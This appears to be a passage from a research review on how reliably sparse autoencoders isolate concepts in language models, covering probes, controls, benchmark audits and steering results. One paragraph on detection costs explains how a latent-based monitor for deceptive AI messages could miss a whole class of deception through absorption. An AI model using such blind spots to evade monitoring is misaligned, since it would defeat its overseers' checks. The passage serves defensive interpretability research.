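A dictionary could therefore explain more than 85% of such a concept's variance while losing the part that most influences the answer. These experiments don't show that sparse autoencoders lose that part, but they do show that its importance depends on the task. When the researchers changed the token directions for a line's length from the forties to the sixties, Claude's answer to a question about the length changed from 46 to 65. The same change had no effect on where Claude broke the lines when it was continuing the text.

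## How to test whether a concept has been isolated, and what failure costs

An accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary has isolated a particular concept, so researchers have to look for the concept itself. If they search for a latent that responds to it and find none, there are three possible causes:

- The model doesn't represent the concept in that layer.
- The model represents the concept, but the dictionary has no decoder direction for it.
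- The dictionary has the right direction, but the encoder fails to switch the latent on.

How to fix a failure depends on its cause. An autoencoder can't recover a concept that the activations don't contain, and changing the encoder can't make up for a missing decoder direction.

### Telling the causes apart

If a linear probe on the original activations detects the concept in new text, the activations contain it. If the probe fails, the activations may still contain the concept in a form that a linear probe can't read. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million concepts, 100 of them active at once. Leaving out constant factors, sparse optimisation could recover them from about 920 dimensions, while a linear map that works for every combination would need about 20,000. A typical model has about 4,000. But Vompa's formula for a typical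 combination gives only about 1,400 dimensions, so a linear probe should find most concepts in ordinary text and fail mainly on unusual combinations.

Researchers can test whether a direction is missing from the decoder or the encoder is faulty by keeping the decoder and replacing the encoder with sparse inference. For each activation, sparse inference runs a separate search for the few latent values that best reconstruct it. Suppose again that the word "short" produces the activation f₁ + f₂, where f₁ stands for "begins with S" and f₂ for "short". The table gives the values of the S latent and the "short" latent, in that order, with the squared error in brackets.

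| Fault | Decoder directions | Values from the encoder | Values from sparse inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder misreads "short" | f₁ and f₂ | 0 and 1 (1) | 1 and 1 (0) |
| The dictionary has no S direction | f₂ only | none and 1 (1) | none and 1 (1) |
| The "short" latent has absorbed S | f₁ and f₁ + f₂ | 0 and 1 (0) | 0 and 1 (0) |

Sparse inference switches the S latent on only if the encoder caused the failure. It leaves the latent off in cases of absorption, because the decoder direction for "short" already supplies the S content, so a better encoder would not help. A probe for S can distinguish absorption from a missing direction. It detects S in the reconstruction after absorption, but only in the residual error if the direction is missing.

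An encoder can miss a feature even when the decoder has a direction that closely matches it. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment by Bal (2026) with 22 features, each matched by a decoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of the 22 matching latents never activated when their feature was present, compared with up to 17 in a degraded dictionary.

Makelov and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders can mostly miss a concept that GPT-2 Small uses. In the sentences about Mary and John, one attention head uses both the name to predict and the repeated name, and removing either had a similar effect on the model's prediction. The autoencoders learned latents for many of the names to predict but for few of the repeated names, whose vectors were slightly shorter. When the researchers artificially shortened the vectors for the names to predict, the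 autoencoders learned more of the repeated names, which the longer vectors had kept them from learning.

### Sparse inference with the true dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested which part fails by generating artificial activations from known features and withholding some combinations during training. With three features, for example, the training data might contain features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. A classifier must tell whether feature 1 is above 0.5. It can do well in training by tracking feature 2, which always accompanies feature 1. Testing on the withheld combination exposes this shortcut.

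Given the true feature directions, sparse inference succeeded at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. It predicted the label on withheld combinations with about 97% accuracy. The paper reports an average correlation between true and recovered values of at least 0.95 in its results but at least 0.83 in its conclusion. By either figure, the activations contained enough information to recover the features.

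The learned dictionaries did much worse. The autoencoders' decoder directions were substantially wrong, and replacing the encoder with sparse inference on the same decoder hardly helped. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between inferring the latent values and adjusting the directions, reached 92% accuracy on withheld combinations with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With 10,000 features, its correlation with the true values fell to about 0.3. In a smaller test with 100 features, 1,000 samples raised the classical method's correlation from about 0.5 to about 0.98, but more data did not close the gap for the autoencoders.

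The main problem in these experiments was the dictionary. Engels and colleagues' result suggests the same for language models, since a stronger encoder reduced the unexplained variance by only 3–5%. But nobody can run the decisive test on a language model, because it requires knowing the true directions.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only compare classifier accuracy on eight text-classification tasks. For Gemma 2 2B, the average was 95.8% with classical dictionary learning, 95.6% with the raw activations and 94.6% with a TopK autoencoder. The classifiers could use every latent, so these scores don't show whether any single latent isolates a concept. The tasks also didn't test withheld combinations of concepts, where the differences had been largest on the artificial data.

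### Board games with a known state

Board games are a middle ground between artificial data and ordinary text. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied two small transformers, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello. The models receive only lists of moves, but researchers can work out the position after every move. For chess, the team defined 768 properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. They trained more than 500 dictionaries for each game.

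One study used two scores, coverage and board reconstruction. Coverage takes the F1 of the best single latent for each property and averages it over all properties. Board reconstruction first selects every latent that indicates a property with a precision of at least 0.95 on 1,000 games. On another 1,000 games, it predicts that the property is present whenever any of its selected latents fires, and then calculates F1 for the whole board.

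| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probes show that the model represents nearly all the properties, so the low coverage can't be due to properties missing from the model. The reconstruction rule accepts any of several precise latents, so its high scores suggest that many properties are unions of narrower cases, which different latents detect. For example, one latent might indicate a knight on f3 in one common arrangement of pieces, and another might indicate it in a different arrangement.

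Coverage also weights all properties equally, so a black king on a1 counts as much as a white pawn on e2, while board reconstruction depends mostly on common placements, some of which are easy to guess. Shi and colleagues report that reconstruction in the chess model's first layer was 0.52, even though probes found little information about the board there. It fell to 0.01 when they excluded pieces on their starting squares.

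Controls matter for probes too. A probe on a chess model with random weights scored 0.89 for castling rights, which depend partly on how many moves the players have made. On the trained model, probes had an F1 below 0.95 for 6 of 15 strategic concepts, such as pins. The dictionaries did worst on the same concepts, which suggests that they failed partly because the model represents those concepts weakly.

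### Scores that random directions can reach

Most concepts in ordinary text have no equivalent of the chessboard to check against, so researchers rely on indirect scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested reconstruction on artificial data. They mixed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once, and gave each dictionary the correct width and L0. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK dictionary explained about 67% of the variance but matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8, while a TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of them.

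With more realistic frequencies, every design explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A dictionary can reconstruct activations in 100 dimensions fairly well without the right directions, because any large set of directions contains so many possible combinations of 20.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained dictionaries on language models while holding part of each one at or near its random starting point:

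- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, and only the encoder learns.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random reading directions, and the decoder and the cut-offs learn.
- A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160 on Gemma 2 2B. The probing scores are accuracies, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language.

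| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

According to the paper's summary, the controls match trained dictionaries on one-latent probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72), but these figures come from different controls, and no single control did well on everything. Across all the models and layers tested, the fully trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

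The soft-frozen decoder's success at editing doesn't show that random directions are enough, because its directions can partly align with features during training. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen decoder did clearly worse than the soft-frozen one.

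The one-latent probing result is more troubling, because the frozen decoder's directions really are random. The dictionary has 73,728 latents, so almost any concept will correlate with some of them. A latent that predicts a concept moderately well is therefore weak evidence that training found a feature.

The trained and soft-frozen dictionaries differ even less when judged by written descriptions of their latents. A language model given a latent's description predicted where the latent would fire with an accuracy of 0.90 for the trained dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

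### Dictionaries for untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. They trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, the latents from the random models were about as easy to describe as those from the trained models, especially for the larger models. As a control, they gave each token in the trained models a new random vector every time it appeared, and the interpretability scores fell to about chance.

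A random transformer still turns each token into a consistent vector, so a dictionary can learn an easily described latent for a single word. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread across different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones, a difference the description scores did not capture.

The chess dictionaries show a much clearer contrast, with coverage of 0.48 for the trained model and 0.11 for the random one, because the board position depends on the whole sequence of moves. A random control is therefore most useful for concepts the model has to work out from context. "Begins with S" depends only on the token, so a probe might find it in a random model too.

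### The exception on causal control

One test distinguishes trained directions from random ones. Makelov and colleagues edited a few latents to change a name, or the order of the names, in GPT-2 Small's activations. They then checked whether the model's prediction matched the prediction from replacing the whole activation. Autoencoders trained on the Mary and John sentences did much better than versions with frozen random decoders.

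Autoencoders trained on ordinary web text did only about as well as the frozen versions, and researchers often had to change 32 or more latents to get a noticeable effect. With dictionaries built from labels, removing one latent and adding another was enough. The test can therefore detect useful learning, but it found little in the dictionaries researchers usually train.

### An audit of SAEBench

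Researchers usually compare dictionaries with SAEBench, the collection of tests behind the earlier results on width. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined its general quality scores. To measure noise, Chanin scored one Gemma Scope dictionary five times with different random seeds. If two dictionaries are each scored once, their scores must differ by about 3.9 standard deviations for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

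| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probe on one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Predicting activity from a description | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Removing an unwanted concept, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Disrupting one concept but not others, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

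Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.03 between their trained and frozen decoders on the five-dataset probing test. That gap is too small for this test to establish from one run of each decoder, and it wasn't statistically significant over their three runs either.

The tests in the last two rows have a more serious problem. With 500 latents zeroed, both scores fell as the dictionaries trained, which would mean that training made them worse. With the standard setting of 10 latents, the removal score also fell for two of the four dictionaries. Shi and colleagues report that on artificial data, a perfect dictionary, with correct directions and exact latent values, had a lower removal score than 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends abandoning both tests. The finding that wider dictionaries are worse at removing an unwanted concept relied on the removal score, so it is weaker than it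 first appeared. The audit did not cover the absorption metric.

Even the better scores often can't separate similar dictionaries. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka dictionary three times each, and only 7 of 34 scores showed a difference between variants that was clearly larger than chance. Of those seven, four measured reconstruction, two came from the 113-dataset probes, and one came from the editing test.

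A dictionary can score high on accuracy without recovering the true feature directions. On the artificial data, accuracy on single features exceeded 0.99 for dictionaries whose average cosine similarity with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A latent can activate on the right inputs and still have a decoder direction that would alter other features if used for an edit.

### Costs for detection

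For a concept with labelled examples, the obvious alternative to a latent is a probe on the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two in four situations where a dictionary might help: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Shi and colleagues report that the dictionary-based probes did worse on average in all four, though they won on some datasets. Adding the dictionary-based probes to a collection of other methods gave no consistent improvement.

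In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and announced that it was giving the method a lower priority.

Other studies have found that classifiers built on latents do better than ones built on raw activations, but the result depends on the baseline. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that one such study combined latents from a whole text but compared them with the activation at the last token only. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, the apparent advantage of combining latents shrank when the baseline also used the whole text.

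The harm from a poorly isolated concept depends on which examples the latent misses. Suppose a monitor for deceptive messages uses a latent with a recall of 0.9, and each deceptive message contains three tokens on which it should fire. If the misses are independent, the monitor overlooks one deceptive message in 1,000. But if absorption stops the latent from firing on one kind of deception, which makes up a tenth of the deceptive messages, the monitor overlooks one in ten, and checking more tokens in each message doesn't help.

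### Costs for steering

Dictionaries have also done badly at steering. AxBench (Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that they were not competitive with prompting, fine-tuning or simple directions computed from labelled examples, according to Shi and colleagues.

*CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering can make a model answer in a chosen language. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages, and its score combines the share of answers in the right language with their relevance to the question. On Llama 3.1 8B, the main results were:

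| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations in two languages | 84.5 |
| Neurons selected for each language | 80.1 |
| Instruction in English to use the language | 67.7 |
| Difference between average latent values in two languages | 42.3 |

The dictionary did fairly well for Chinese, scoring 85.4 against 97.6 for the difference between activations. For Vietnamese it scored 11.3 against 96.9.

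It is tempting to conclude that the dictionary failed to isolate the languages, but the experiment didn't test this. Let Δ be the difference between the average latent values, α the steering strength and e the residual error, which the researchers kept. Leaving out the decoder's offset, the edited activation is

D(z + αΔ/‖Δ‖) + e = x + αDΔ/‖Δ‖

Both methods therefore add a fixed vector to the original activation x. The dictionary's vector points along the difference between the average reconstructions, so it omits any part of the difference between the languages that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Its length also depends on how the decoder directions overlap. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the best settings used layer 20 for the activations and layer 25 for the latents. The 42-point gap is evidence against steering with the dictionary's vector, but some of the gap may come from the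 difference in layer or vector length. The method also changes many latents at once, so the result doesn't show whether any single latent isolates a language.

### The case for discovery

These comparisons all start with a concept researchers have already named. Peng and colleagues reply that dictionaries are most useful for finding concepts nobody thought to label. The base64 latent that turned out to respond to encoded text is a small example.

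Samuel Marks and colleagues offer a more practical test, which traces the latents a model uses for a task. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a person could then edit this circuit of latents to change how a classifier generalised to new cases. Shi and colleagues report that about 100 latents in Pythia-70M accounted for most of the model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But removing the part of the activations that the dictionary couldn't reconstruct badly disrupted the model.

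In another success, Makelov and colleagues found that the latents they could interpret in dictionaries trained on web text matched the known role of every attention head they studied. The latents also suggested several details of the mechanism that earlier researchers hadn't reported.

Researchers looking for new concepts can tolerate some failures that would ruin a detector. A precise latent with poor recall may be enough to suggest a concept, and researchers can then collect labels and train a probe to find the cases the latent misses. A concept with no latent is a bigger loss, because nobody knows to look for it. In the artificial data with realistic frequencies, nearly all the missing features were rare, and unusual behaviour in a language model may also depend on rare features.

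Anthropic's research in 2026 has used other methods as well as dictionaries. Its study of line breaks combined the two, and its work on a global workspace found influential directions without an autoencoder. According to Shi and colleagues, only a small fraction of a dictionary's directions aligned with those influential directions, and the rest mostly represented syntax and other low-level properties.

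### Checking one concept in one dictionary

These results suggest the following order of tests:

1. **Define the concept and collect examples.** Include rare forms of the concept and counterexamples that closely resemble it. Keep some examples aside for the final measurements.
2. **Probe the original activations.** If the probe fails, try other layers and a nonlinear probe before concluding that the model doesn't represent the concept. If it succeeds, repeat it on a copy of the model with random weights. A similar score there means that the probe may be reading the tokens themselves and not something the model learned.
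3. **Find the best single latent and measure it on the examples kept aside.** This separation matters because, with 100 examples, the best of 16,000 latents that fire at random on half of them would have an accuracy of about 70%. Report precision and recall separately for each form of the concept. If a latent fires on all of 300 random examples, its recall is probably at least 99%, but a rare form needs a sample of its own.
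4. **If one latent isn't enough, examine several.** Check whether they fire on different examples, as in a union, or together, as in a sum. Run the same search on a dictionary with a frozen random decoder. If that does equally well, the latents are poor evidence that training found the concept.
5. **If the concept still seems to be missing, find out where it was lost.** Probe the reconstruction and the residual error, then replace the encoder with sparse inference. If the latent starts to fire correctly, the encoder was at fault. If the probe finds the concept only in the residual error and sparse inference doesn't help, the dictionary lacks the direction. If the probe finds it in the reconstruction, other latents carry it.
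6. **Change the latent and measure the effect on the model.** Keep the residual error, and compare the result with equally large changes along the probe's direction and along random directions. Measure the effect on related concepts as well, since a latent that detects the right concept can still alter others.
7. **Repeat the tests on a dictionary trained with another random seed.** If the concept has a clean latent in only one of them, its isolation depended partly on chance.
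8. **Compare the latent with the simplest alternative for the intended use.** For detection this is a probe with the same labels, and for steering it is a prompt or the difference between average activations. If the alternative works better, use it, even if the latent has passed every other test.
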